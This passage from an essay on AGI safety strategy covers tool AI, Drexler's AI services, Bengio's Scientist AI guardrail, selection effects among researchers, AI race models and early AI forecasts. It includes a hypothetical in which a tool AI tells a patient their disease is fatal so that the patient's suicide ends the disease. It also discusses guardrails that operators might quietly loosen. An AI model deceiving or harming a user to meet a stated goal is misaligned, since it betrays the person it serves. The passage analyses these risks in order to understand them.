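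It is less clear that the lessons will carry over to much more capable systems. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, said that the fastest route to AGI was probably a "massive kluge" of machine learning and narrow programs. Engineers who write autopilot software use a very different architecture because they want guarantees about its behaviour. If AGI with such guarantees also needs a different architecture, people who study the kluge may learn mainly how to patch it.

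Legg still favours a fairly direct approach. In *System Two Safety* (2023), he suggested that the best way to build a safe AGI might be "to do the obvious thing". His standard was an AGI at least as ethical as a competent, highly ethical person, though he admitted people should aim for more.

Companies built and studied early systems, as Goertzel's programme proposed, but they did not take its last step, which was to stop so that humanity could make a collective decision. Learning from a working system protects people only if they have time to use what they learn before someone builds the next one.

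### Tool AI

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute for neglecting what he thought might be a much safer kind of AGI. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by factors such as distance and traffic and displays the best one. It doesn't drive the car, and it has no reason to trick the user into taking a particular route. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints his criticism.

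Karnofsky proposed building AGI as a "tool" rather than an "agent". Both calculate which action would score highest on some measure, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool describes it, its likely results and the alternatives, and leaves the decision to a person. Karnofsky thought a tool AGI could be extraordinarily useful, and might help so much with Friendly AI that earlier theory would no longer matter. He expected AGI to work like this by default, because almost all software did.

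Yudkowsky granted that this might be the best design, but he thought describing it in plain English hid most of the difficulty. No planner can examine every possible action, so it needs clever ways to search. His example was the Rubik's Cube. Researchers spent 15 years proving that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 finding a program that could solve any position in 20. A tool that outdid humanity at such problems would have to do original research and write its own code, so its first step already involves much of what makes AGI hard to control.

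Its second step isn't easy either. If Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, the full explanation is a search through billions of positions. A tool might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and no person could check the claim. Suppose its designers then tell it to prefer plans whose results the user can predict accurately. In an example Yudkowsky took from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool predicts that the patient will commit suicide if told the disease will certainly be fatal, which would get rid of the disease at no cost, so it tells the patient that.

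This example applies only to a tool that chooses its reports for their effect on the user. Karnofsky had ruled out such a tool; his would just display its calculation. But that calculation would be too complicated for people to follow, so somebody would still have to summarize it honestly, and he did not explain how.

In 2011, Tallinn asked Karnofsky whether it would be trivial to add a loop that used a tool AGI's predictions to pursue a goal. Karnofsky answered, "Probably though not definitely". Someone who publishes a tool AGI may therefore have given everyone else nearly everything needed to build an agent.

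### Comprehensive AI services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, wanted to do without a single all-purpose mind. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he observed that studies of superintelligence usually assume a rational agent pursuing goals, an idea that began as an idealised model of human decision-makers. He started instead from how people develop AI systems and what those systems do.

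The slides for Drexler's *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019) argue that no single AI system has to be general, as long as the whole collection of systems can produce one for any task. In this account, AI systems perform tasks, or services. They come from research and development, which is itself a collection of tasks, so AI can take over more and more of it. This makes the technology improve faster, and eventually AI can provide any service, including the development of new ones.

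*Book Review Reframing Superintelligence* gives the example of a superintelligent Google Translate. It might know hundreds of languages and handle multilingual puns, but it would still be a translation app with no wish to take over the world. Drexler allows for agents, which he calls "a class of service-providing products", but denies that progress needs them (quoted in Pablo's 2022 Effective Altruism Forum entry).

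In 2023 Drexler thought his model still fitted reality quite well, even though he had not anticipated anything like language models. He was right that companies would develop agents as products. However, a single language model can now translate, write programs and play unfamiliar games, so individual systems have much of the general ability. It is easier to make a general agent from one of these systems than from a collection of translation apps.

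Drexler's proposal also relies on automated AI research, which can move faster than people can check it even if none of the services has goals of its own. And some customers would want agents, not just services. One reader objected that an agent told to make money by any means, with little supervision, would be very valuable to its owner even if separate services could do all the economy's productive work.

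### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, would leave out agency during training as well. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without acting in it. One part generates theories to explain data, and another uses them to answer questions with probabilities. Scientists could use it in their research, including research on building more intelligent AI safely. It could also serve as a guardrail by checking what other AI systems propose to do.

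Karnofsky assumed that a program without an instruction to act would have no goals, but language models make this harder to believe. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* notes how well GPT-3 could play the part of an agent, though it had learned only to predict text. A system that learns to imitate people's writing may also learn to imitate their goals.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to prevent this in two ways. First, they would rewrite the training data. If someone writes that a vaccine is dangerous, the data would record that this person made the claim, where and when. The system would then have to explain the claim, which might be false, instead of learning to repeat it. The data would record only things like direct measurements and proofs as facts. Second, training would reward the system for fitting a fixed set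 of data and never for what happens after people read its answers, so it would get no reward for a lie that gets results.

As a guardrail, the system would estimate how much an action raises the chance of harm, which Bengio and colleagues measure in log-odds. The log-odds of an event with probability *p* are the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). Suppose the probability of harm is 1 in 10,000 if an AI agent does nothing and 1 in 1,000 if it acts. The log-odds are about −9.2 and −6.9, so acting adds 2.3. If the operator has set the limit at 1, the guardrail blocks the action.

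A system could be accurate on most questions and still underestimate harm where it matters. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce such a system. Their main idea is that a catastrophe would take many coordinated errors. Suppose, for illustration, that it would take 20 errors, each with a one in ten chance of happening by accident. If the errors are independent, the chance of all 20 is 1 in 10^20. If they share a cause, it could be as high as one in ten. The proof therefore holds only if nothing in training pushes the errors in the same dangerous direction, which is why the system must never learn from the effects of its answers.

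The guarantee doesn't cover misuse of an honest system, or isolated mistakes caused by too little data or computation. It also compares the system with the best conclusions one could draw from its data, which may not reveal every hazard.

So far, the evidence for Scientist AI is mostly theoretical. Bengio and colleagues list what the program that rewrites the data must do, but do not provide a finished algorithm. In June 2025, Bengio founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, to build the system, with $40 million from donors. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, and the system will first be used as a guardrail for models such as Claude and Gemini. Until then, nobody can say how well a complete system would work, or whether it could keep up with the agents it is supposed to check.

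The proof also would not stop anyone from turning the system into an agent, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. They would put any agency a task requires into separate, readable code and make that code submit its plans to the guardrail. But someone with a copy of the system could write the code without the guardrail. Scientist AI may be a better answer than tool AI to the worry that goals will appear by themselves, but it is no better protected against people who add goals on purpose.

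### The cost of holding back

Some people accept that unfinished AI is risky but think that stopping is riskier. In the 2009 discussion about rebuilding EURISKO, a reader called rwallace argued that fear of AI could itself doom humanity. According to rwallace, people can't survive forever on one planet, and they need better tools for managing complexity to develop the more advanced technology that survival requires. rwallace added that societies in which science flourishes are rare and don't last long, and that industrial civilisation might not be able to start again because the easily accessible fossil fuels that helped start it are largely gone. rwallace suggested that a young researcher who would have learned something crucial from EURISKO might have been frightened off and might now be reconsidering a job offer from a video game company.

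One reader answered that these are slow dangers, and that it is unwise to increase a fast danger to reduce a slow one. Another pointed out that the argument needs six things to be true at once, and estimated the probability of each. The table shows these estimates and what happens if fear of AI leads to a ban that stops the research.

| What has to be true | Objector's estimate | With an effective ban |
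|---|---|---|
| Progress depends on breakthroughs in managing complexity | 50% | 50% |
| Strong recursive self-improvement is impossible | 90% | 90% |
| Near-future AGI is neither dangerous nor possible | 90% | 90% |
| Someone working on this kind of AI is crucial to the breakthroughs | 10% | 10% |
| Fear of AI stops them | 1% | 100% |
| The period in which science can flourish is short | 5% | 5% |
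| All six | about 1 in 50,000 | about 1 in 500 |

The argument succeeds only if continuing the research adds less risk than stopping it would. The objector's figures give a 19% chance that strong self-improvement is possible, or that near-future AGI is possible or dangerous. Suppose that the research can cause a catastrophe only in that case, and that losing the future to AI is as bad as losing it to stagnation. Continuing is then the better bet only if the research adds less than about a 1 in 9,400 chance of catastrophe in that case. With an effective ban, the threshold rises to about 1%.

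Rwallace would have chosen different numbers, and the fourth is probably too low for a ban. The objector set it at 10% because an important problem will attract many talented people, but a ban would stop them too. Raising it to 50% puts the threshold at about 5%. So the argument is weak against researchers who hold back voluntarily, since others have been quick to take their place, but it deserves more attention as an objection to a permanent worldwide ban.

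Goertzel put the argument more personally. He expected AGI to cure diseases and greatly extend life, and told people who would delay it over speculative concerns, "you're killing my grandma". In a later discussion of tool AI, a commenter estimated that about 100,000 lives a day were at stake. That is 36.5 million a year, or a little under 0.5% of the 8 billion people now alive. Even if AGI would prevent all these deaths from its first day, a year's delay that cut the risk of AI killing everyone by half a percentage point would be expected to save more of the people now alive than it let die. If future generations count too, a much smaller reduction would be enough.

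This version is stronger against long delays. On the same figures, a 20-year pause would have to cut the risk by about nine percentage points, and people who want one need some reason to think it would.

### Whether a limited system stays limited

Karnofsky, Drexler and Bengio all describe systems that would be safer than a general agent as long as they stayed limited. Their critics mostly doubt that the systems would stay limited, because customers will pay for the capabilities left out. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* points out that drivers really want to arrive without having to drive, rather than to get good directions.

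Keeping a person in charge also slows a system down. If human approval takes half the time of each stock trade, even infinitely fast software can only double the speed of trading, and a rival that doesn't need human approval will win. Eventually the person may stop improving the decisions at all. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square.

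The essay adds that agents will also be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose its own data and experiments learns more from less data. An agent can do anything a tool can by not acting, so the best agent should perform at least as well as the best tool. This assumes the agent has learned when not to act, and much of the worry about agents is that they won't have learned this. A company comparing test scores might still choose the agent.

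Karnofsky answered part of this by arguing that a programmer who releases an agent to gain power is already ignoring ordinary caution, and would probably ignore a theory of Friendliness too. He concluded that the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. This is a fair point against Yudkowsky's research plan, but it also means that a tool AGI is safe only if the security works.

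Another reader thought that people always build whatever they discover they can build. Someone objected that, as far as anyone knows, nobody has built a cobalt bomb, a nuclear weapon designed to spread as much fallout as possible. The example suggests that restraint can last when nobody would profit from breaking it. But companies can profit from agents, and Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the leading AI companies were increasingly focused on building them. Karnofsky had expected AGI to be a tool by default. Language models began as something close to a tool, producing text for people to read, and their developers then gave them the means to act.

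A guardrail may survive commercial pressure better than a tool, because it is sold alongside agents rather than in place of them. A company liable for damage its agent causes might be glad to have one. But the checks take time and sometimes block harmless, profitable actions. An operator who falls behind a rival could raise the limit on acceptable harm without removing the guardrail, and customers might not notice until something went wrong.

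## Who chooses to work on AGI, and what selection effects prove

A guardrail protects people only if the builders of AGI choose to use it and keep it strict, so it matters who those builders are. In *Above-Average AI Scientists*, Yudkowsky wrote that AGI "attracts people who fail to comprehend the difficulty". He thought a brilliant researcher might have tried to build AGI in the early days because nobody knew it was hard. By 2008, in his view, the best researchers knew what they could and couldn't do and made their careers in mainstream AI, which left AGI mostly to people who underestimated its difficulty.

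This claim describes a selection effect, a pattern caused by who gets into a group rather than by what happens to them there. If Yudkowsky was right, AGI researchers could be overconfident as a group even if working on AGI doesn't make anyone overconfident.

### How careful people can make up an overoptimistic field

Suppose AGI is really 40 years away, and every AI researcher estimates the wait. Their estimates are unbiased, meaning that the errors average out to zero, but the standard deviation is 15 years, so about two-thirds fall between 25 and 55 years. Only the most optimistic tenth of researchers work on AGI, because the rest think it is too far off to be worth a career.

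If the estimates follow a normal distribution, the people who enter are those who expect to wait less than about 21 years. The average of the lowest tenth of a normal distribution is 1.755 standard deviations below the overall average, so the average entrant expects to wait

40 − 1.755 × 15 ≈ 14 years

Researchers in the field are on average 26 years too optimistic, though none of them reasoned badly. The nine-tenths who stay out expect AGI to take about 43 years on average, which is only three years off.

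The error shrinks if people disagree less or if optimism matters less to their choice. With a standard deviation of 5 years, the average entrant expects to wait 31 years. With the original standard deviation, but with the more optimistic half entering instead of the top tenth, the average is 28 years. This second case may be closer to the present. Working on AGI took unusual optimism in 2008 because researchers risked ridicule, but now it is a well-paid job.

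Economists know a similar problem as the winner's curse. Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner of an auction may have paid too much, because all the other bidders thought the item was worth less. A sensible bidder allows for this by bidding below their own estimate. An AGI researcher could adjust their estimates in a similar way. Someone who reasonably expects AGI in 14 years, but then learns that nine out of ten equally well-informed colleagues expect a longer wait, should move a long way towards their colleagues' view.

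The model assumes that people enter the field because they think AGI is near, but some have other reasons. Yudkowsky had used Scott Aaronson's attempt to build an AI at age 12 as an example of not seeing the problem. Aaronson replied under the essay that he hadn't really expected to succeed. He wanted to see how far he could get, and he learned something about writing user interfaces. He thought budding computer scientists should spend a few days on the P versus NP problem, with almost no chance of solving it, to get a feel for why it is hard. He asked whether some AGI researchers might be doing the same, and might succeed at something even if they failed to build AGI.

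Yudkowsky answered that one can also learn something by taking apart an alarm clock, and that people who set out to do something shouldn't lower their standard when they seem likely to fail. The advice is reasonable, but it doesn't answer Aaronson's point about evidence. Someone who gives AGI a 2% chance of success may still think it the best use of a career, so choosing to work on it doesn't show that they think it is easy.

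Another reader complained that Yudkowsky trusted his own judgement more than other people's. When celebrated AI researchers said human-level AI was a long way off, Yudkowsky replied that they couldn't know, yet he thought he could tell from a few minutes' conversation that someone couldn't contribute to building it. Yudkowsky answered that judging people is much easier than predicting when AI will arrive, and that he had said only that these people couldn't have solved the problem, not that they couldn't contribute.

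A similar doubt applies to his claim that the best researchers showed good judgement by staying out of AGI. To make that choice well, they needed to know only that they couldn't build AGI themselves, which is easier than knowing when someone else will. Their absence is therefore weak evidence of how hard AGI would be for the next generation.

### What the predictions show

AI Impacts, a project that studies forecasts about AI, looked for this effect in public predictions that MIRI had collected. One of its researchers sorted the people who made them into AGI researchers, other AI researchers, futurists and everyone else. He didn't think he had looked at their predicted dates first, though he probably knew some of the dates already. The project then worked out the first year by which each person thought human-level AI was more likely than not to have arrived.

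The medians for predictions made since 2000 come from AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, and the numbers of statements come from AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts*.

| Group | Statements | Median predicted year |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

Grace (2015) reports in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* that about 85% of the AGI researchers gave an earlier date than the median AI researcher. If that means 11 of the 13, chance alone would produce such a lopsided result in that direction only about 3% to 6% of the time. The difference is therefore probably real, but its size is very uncertain, ranging from about five years between the most optimistic members of the two groups to at least sixty between the least optimistic. People also made these predictions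 over at least 12 years, so a prediction of 2033 counts the same whether someone made it in 2001, expecting to wait 32 years, or in 2012, expecting to wait 21.

Grace offers three explanations for the gap. The first is selection, as in the model above. The second is the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take, which could lead AGI researchers to expect AGI too soon. The third is expertise. Perhaps AGI really was close, and the people working on it could see this before anyone else.

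If the AGI researchers knew more than other people, then other people should have trusted their forecasts over anyone else's. But if the researchers had entered the field because they were already optimistic, or had fallen for the planning fallacy, other people should have added some years to the dates they predicted.

Grace tried to tell the explanations apart by looking at the spread of predicted dates within each group. If the planning fallacy were responsible, the AGI researchers' predicted waits might all be a fixed fraction of the other researchers', say half. If selection were responsible, the AGI researchers' dates should look like the early part of the other group's range. If the AGI researchers had expertise, they might avoid certain dates or agree more closely with one another. But these patterns look much alike on a graph, and all of them roughly fit the data, as expected with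 only 13 statements from one group and 16 from the other.

Grace found it hard to imagine that selection explained none of the gap. AI Impacts estimated the selection bias at no more than about two decades, because the planning fallacy and expertise could each explain part of the difference. Most of the error should be in the AGI researchers' forecasts, since they are a smaller and more unusual group than the other AI researchers. In the model, too, those who enter AGI research are off by 26 years and the rest by three.

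Asking people before they chose a field, and again once they had a project of their own, when they expected AGI could separate selection from the planning fallacy. Selection would show up as early dates from the start, and the planning fallacy as dates that moved closer once they had the project. Nobody did this for the people in MIRI's collection. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the subject, still cites AI Impacts when it warns that surveys may include too many optimists.

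The people who attended AGI conferences selected themselves by their beliefs. In December 2012, researchers polled participants at two such conferences in Oxford. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) describes them as committed to the view that AI should return from technical details to general intelligence. Few people who thought AGI impossible would have paid to attend.

A similar gap exists today between the staff of an AI company and the US public. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

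All three of Grace's explanations fit these figures too. People who expect rapid progress are more likely to apply to Anthropic, and once there, they forecast the success of their own project. They also know more about it. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of the staff said it cut the time for suitable tasks to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of the public. So the staff have seen AI do more than most people have, at least in their own kind of work. The explanations are even harder to separate with this survey than with MIRI's collection, because it compares staff with the general public rather than with other AI researchers.

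### A biased route to a true belief

Even if selection explained the whole gap, AGI researchers wouldn't necessarily be wrong. The model makes them too optimistic only because it assumes the average estimate is correct. If AGI were instead 14 years away and researchers as a whole guessed 40 on average, the same selection would pick out the people who happened to be right. A selection effect can show that a group's agreement is weak evidence, because its members would have agreed whether or not they were right, but showing that the group is mistaken requires evidence about AGI itself.

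People who join a field because they believe its goal is possible can be right about that and still be decades from reaching it. In 1863, enthusiasts in France founded a society to promote heavier-than-air flight. Its members joined because they believed such flight was possible, and they were right. But the first powered aeroplane flight came forty years later, and the Wright brothers, who made it, had not been born when the society began.

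The Wright brothers also illustrate why the average entrant may not matter much. Yudkowsky described the typical person at an AGI conference, but it takes only one team to build AGI. If that team succeeds first because it is much better than the others, we can infer little about it from the field's average.

Yudkowsky had an answer to this, because he expected the community to build AGI by sharing partial successes, not through one outstanding team. In that case typical researchers do matter, since they would supply most of the pieces and decide how to use them. The leading companies are in between. They hire the best people they can find, but each depends on thousands of employees and on methods that others invented.

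### After a breakthrough

Yudkowsky's selection effect depends on able people staying away from AGI work because they doubt they could succeed. He conceded that a breakthrough could bring them in, and this has since happened.

New selection effects have replaced the old one. According to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, many of them through effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. These employees were self-selected for worrying about AI. The company now has more than 5,000 employees and is publicly traded, and former employees told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture.

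Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Dario Amodei feared people were coming to Anthropic for the wrong reasons, and that job candidates faced a blunt question about money. Someone who joins for the pay may have no strong views about when AGI will arrive or how dangerous it is. Such recruits weaken the selection for optimism in the model, but they aren't selected for understanding alignment either.

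Resignations also change who works on AGI. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 over safety and later joined more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters. If the most worried employees are the most likely to quit, those who remain will be less worried on average, even if nobody changes their mind. A survey of AI companies' staff would then show growing confidence in safety even if their systems were no safer. The reverse is also possible, because some people stay at a company they think is dangerous, hoping to make it safer.

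### Who gets heard

Outsiders mostly learn what researchers think from those who speak in public. Goertzel found in 2006 that many AI researchers hid their interest in AGI to protect their reputations. Yudkowsky could judge only the people who came to conferences, joined mailing lists or put their projects on websites. The hidden researchers at least knew that announcing an AGI project would hurt their careers. They may have been more careful in other ways too, but nobody knows because no one's sample included them.

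AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons why early dates for AGI get more publicity than late ones. People tend to say things they think others don't already believe. Someone who expects AGI in ten years is more worried or excited than someone who expects it in a hundred, so they talk about it more. Publishers also prefer alarming books.

Some of the bias comes from how people keep records. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. MIRI's collection lists the bet as a prediction by Kurzweil, who said yes, but not by Kapor, who said no. Similarly, if ten people write books about life in 2050 and each expects AGI in a different decade of the century, only those who expect it before 2050 will have a reason to mention it.

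These effects are weaker in surveys, because a survey asks people who wouldn't otherwise have said anything. AI Impacts found that median dates were earlier in public statements than in surveys, but by less than a decade. That difference is smaller than the gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, but the two add up for anyone who relies on public statements.

Published opinions about AI risk are subject to the same selection effect, because a researcher who expects extinction has much more reason to write an essay about it than one who thinks AI will probably turn out fine.

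### Critics choose their work too

AGI researchers can make the same argument about safety researchers. People who think AI might kill everyone are much more likely to become safety researchers than people who think the danger is negligible. If opinions about the risk vary as widely as opinions about timing, safety researchers as a group will be too pessimistic for the same reason that AGI researchers are too optimistic, even if no one reasons badly.

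*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI professionals in which the safety researchers mostly wanted AGI "eventually, but not soon", while people in industry were more divided. The sample included at most about ten safety researchers, so the figures are weak evidence. Selection would produce a difference in this direction, but so would safety researchers having learned more about the dangers.

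Selection affects sceptics too. Someone who thinks AGI is centuries away may become a critic of AI companies or study the harm that present systems do, but will rarely take a job preparing for AGI. General forecasters, who might look more neutral, may also be a selected group, because those who became convinced that AI was very dangerous may have left forecasting to work on safety.

Arguments about motives are just as easy to reverse. Safety researchers' jobs may depend on people believing that AGI is dangerous, and developers' profits may depend on people believing that the danger is small, but knowing this doesn't help much in judging how large the danger is.

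Everyone who has studied AGI for long had some reason to begin, so there may be no group of experts free of selection effects. Still, a researcher's conclusion is better evidence when it goes against the belief that brought them into the field, as when an AGI researcher expects to fail or a safety researcher concludes that a particular danger is small.

### Whether success selects for care

Even if most people who enter the field are careless, a careful team might be the first to succeed. Suppose 100 teams are trying to build AGI and only 10 take alignment seriously. If care made no difference to speed, a careful team would finish first 10% of the time.

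Care might slow a team down, because a careful team spends time and computing power on tests and sometimes has to abandon a promising design. If care halves a team's chance of being first, the 10 careful teams together count for as much as 5 careless ones, and a careful team wins 5/95, or about 5% of the time. Legg feared this outcome when he told Yudkowsky that a group that solved Friendliness first was unlikely to win. Tim Tyler, another commenter on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, agreed that "the race doesn't usually go to the most cautious".

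But people who think clearly about alignment may also be better at building AI. If each of the 10 careful teams is five times as likely to be first as each of the 90 careless ones, the chance that a careful team wins is 50/140, or about 36%. If taking care also halves a careful team's chances, the figure falls to about 22%. For an even chance of a careful winner, each careful team would have to be nine times as likely to win as each careless one.

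| Effect on a careful team's chance of being first | Chance that a careful team wins |
|---|---|
| Halved | 5% |
| None | 10% |
| Multiplied by 5, then halved | 22% |
| Multiplied by 5 | 36% |
| Multiplied by 9 | 50% |

Anthropic's history is some evidence for the more hopeful rows. Its seven founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough, and five years later Anthropic's models are among the most capable in the world. Concern about safety evidently didn't prevent the founders from competing, but this doesn't show whether Anthropic is careful. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company most likely to get everyone killed. A spokesperson for Anthropic said it aimed to show that AI companies could be careful and still succeed commercially.

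The model also treats care as a fixed trait, but a team may become less careful during the race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which people repeatedly chose between safe development and a faster, unsafe kind that added to their own risk. They made unsafe choices when they fell behind. If companies behave the same way, the teams that stay careful may mostly be those already ahead.

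Theoretical work on races mostly points in the same direction. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises several models, including one from 2016 in which the value of arriving first can weaken a team's incentive to be safe. In another, two firms race towards more capable AI and share the risk of a disaster. They race indefinitely when the risk is low, but don't race at all when it is high enough. Slowing down is harder to sustain if each firm can hide its systems' capabilities.

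*To regulate or not* (2019) likewise found that unsafe development becomes rare in a long race if disaster is likely enough, or if careless teams are likely enough to get caught. Adding teams made matters worse, because a larger group is more likely to contain one that always ignores safety, and that team then wins. These results depend on teams knowing how large the risk is. Teams that underrate the alignment problem would race even when the true risk would stop anyone who understood it.

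Carl Shulman, another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, described how a careful team can justify cutting back on its own precautions. It reasons that a rival is more reckless, so taking fewer precautions is worthwhile if that improves its chance of winning. Shulman thought this reasoning could be sound, but went wrong when people applied it in a biased way. The physicist Joseph Rotblat may have made that mistake. In 1939 he realised that uranium could produce an immensely powerful chain reaction, and at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out he feared a German bomb and confided in colleagues, which helped to start Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

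None of these percentages measures the chance that the winner understands alignment. A careful team may still misunderstand the problem, and being first to build AGI shows mainly that a team knows how to make a system capable. Success selects for alignment only to the extent that customers or regulators can notice misalignment before it is too late, and they wouldn't notice a fault that appears only in a system more capable than any now in use.

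### The unilateralist's curse

In 2008, one of Yudkowsky's readers asked why AGI would be more dangerous if a large crowd of researchers invented it than if a single laboratory did. The reader thought that involving more people would make it safer. The average judgement of many people is usually better than one person's, but the average doesn't decide what happens if any one of them can act alone.

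Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, work out the consequences. Suppose 20 teams could each take some step, such as releasing a system or letting it improve itself, and the step is in fact unsafe. Each team studies the question honestly and has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that the step is safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one team takes the step is

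1 − (1 − 0.05)^20 ≈ 64%

If each team independently has a 5% chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one of five teams does is 23%. The most optimistic team decides for everyone, much as the most optimistic bidder wins an auction. This can happen even if no team is selfish, careless or biased.

Bostrom and his co-authors calculate the chance of a mistake from the size of the harm. If a step has a value of −1, and each team's estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, one team has a 16% chance of thinking the step worthwhile. With four teams, the chance that at least one takes it is about 50%. Teams are less likely to take a much more harmful step by mistake, because they would have to make a larger error to approve it.

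The teams' mistakes aren't fully independent. AI companies read the same papers, use similar tests and hire one another's staff. If 20 companies made only as many independent judgements as four, the chance that at least one would take the wrong step would fall from 64% to 19%. But the calculation also assumes that every team wants only what is good for everyone. A company that profits from the step, or fears that a rival will take it first, is more likely to persuade itself that the step is safe. If this raised each team's chance of a mistake to 10%, the chance that at least one of 20 independent teams would take the step would be 88%.

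Teams that insist on proof of safety face the curse as well. A commenter on *Above-Average AI Scientists* thought Yudkowsky was more likely to convince himself he had proved his AI safe than to actually prove it. The same concern applies to any group looking for such a proof. If the problem is very hard and many teams are working on it, the first to announce a solution may well be one that has overlooked a mistake.

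Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. Teams can share their evidence and reasoning, although sharing is sometimes itself dangerous. They can demand a wider margin of safety when more teams are able to act, just as bidders in an auction bid below their own estimates of an item's value. In one example, a team should go ahead only if its estimate of the benefit exceeds 0.54 standard deviations when there are two teams, or one standard deviation when there are four. Teams can also adopt the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought", agreeing to obey the group while continuing to disagree with it.

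A majority vote would work extremely well in the example of the 20 teams. If each team independently has a 5% chance of making the same mistake, the chance that 11 or more make it is less than one in a billion. Scientists have managed something similar without a formal vote. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. They kept to this until February 1975, when scientists agreed on guidelines at a conference at Asilomar in California.

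A vote among AGI companies would have a worse electorate. Bostrom and his colleagues point out that some people are unable to take a step only because they decided long ago that it was a bad idea and so never developed the means. Researchers who thought AGI too dangerous to build didn't found companies to build it, so they would have no vote. The founders had already judged it worth building, and a majority of them might approve a step that most experts would reject. One remedy is to give a say to people who couldn't take the step themselves, including those it would affect, but someone would have to choose those people and explain why the companies should obey them.

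*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply on LessWrong, objects that people who acted alone have often done great good, as Ignaz Semmelweis did when he told his fellow doctors to wash their hands. The essay argues that people already face plenty of pressure to conform, from lost promotions to prison, and that anyone who wants to stop a project should explain what harm it would do instead of appealing to a general rule. Bostrom and his colleagues had conceded that conformity might not have improved history, though they suspected that people remember the successes of lone actors better than the failures. In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia for hunting, mistakenly thinking that they could do little harm.

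The objection is convincing for most of science, where other people can test a lone researcher's idea and drop it if it is wrong. If Semmelweis had been mistaken, doctors would have washed their hands for nothing. The objection is much less convincing for a step that nobody can reverse, because one team's mistake would do the harm even if the other 19 teams judged correctly. How often this applies to AGI depends on whether people would have time to notice and correct a system's misalignment, and nobody can settle that by arguing about who joins the field.

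## What forecasts and surveys show about researchers' judgement

Researchers' forecasts are a more direct test of their judgement than their reasons for joining the field. AI researchers have published predicted dates since the 1950s, and enough of those dates have passed to show how well researchers judge the capability problem. Hardly anyone has made checkable forecasts about the alignment problem, so the evidence there comes from surveys and from statements by people who work on it.

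### The early forecasts

The founders of the field were optimistic. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) planned for ten men to spend two months studying how machines could use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. They expected "a significant advance" on at least one of these problems by the end of the summer.

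Researchers then made bolder forecasts. Herbert Simon, who had made the prediction about chess, wrote in 1960 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that people would have "substantially solved" the problem of creating AI within a generation. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would overtake people by 1978. By 1970 he had changed his estimate to about 1994, 16 years later than his 1962 guess.

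Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, read these predictions in their original context and found that some were less foolish than their reputation. Simon had added that people would keep their greatest advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. The most extreme forecast may not be genuine. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away, but Minsky denied saying it, and the article also misnamed Alan Turing as "Ronald". John McCarthy told a reporter in 1977 that success would take five to 500 years and required "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", and that the Einsteins had to come first.

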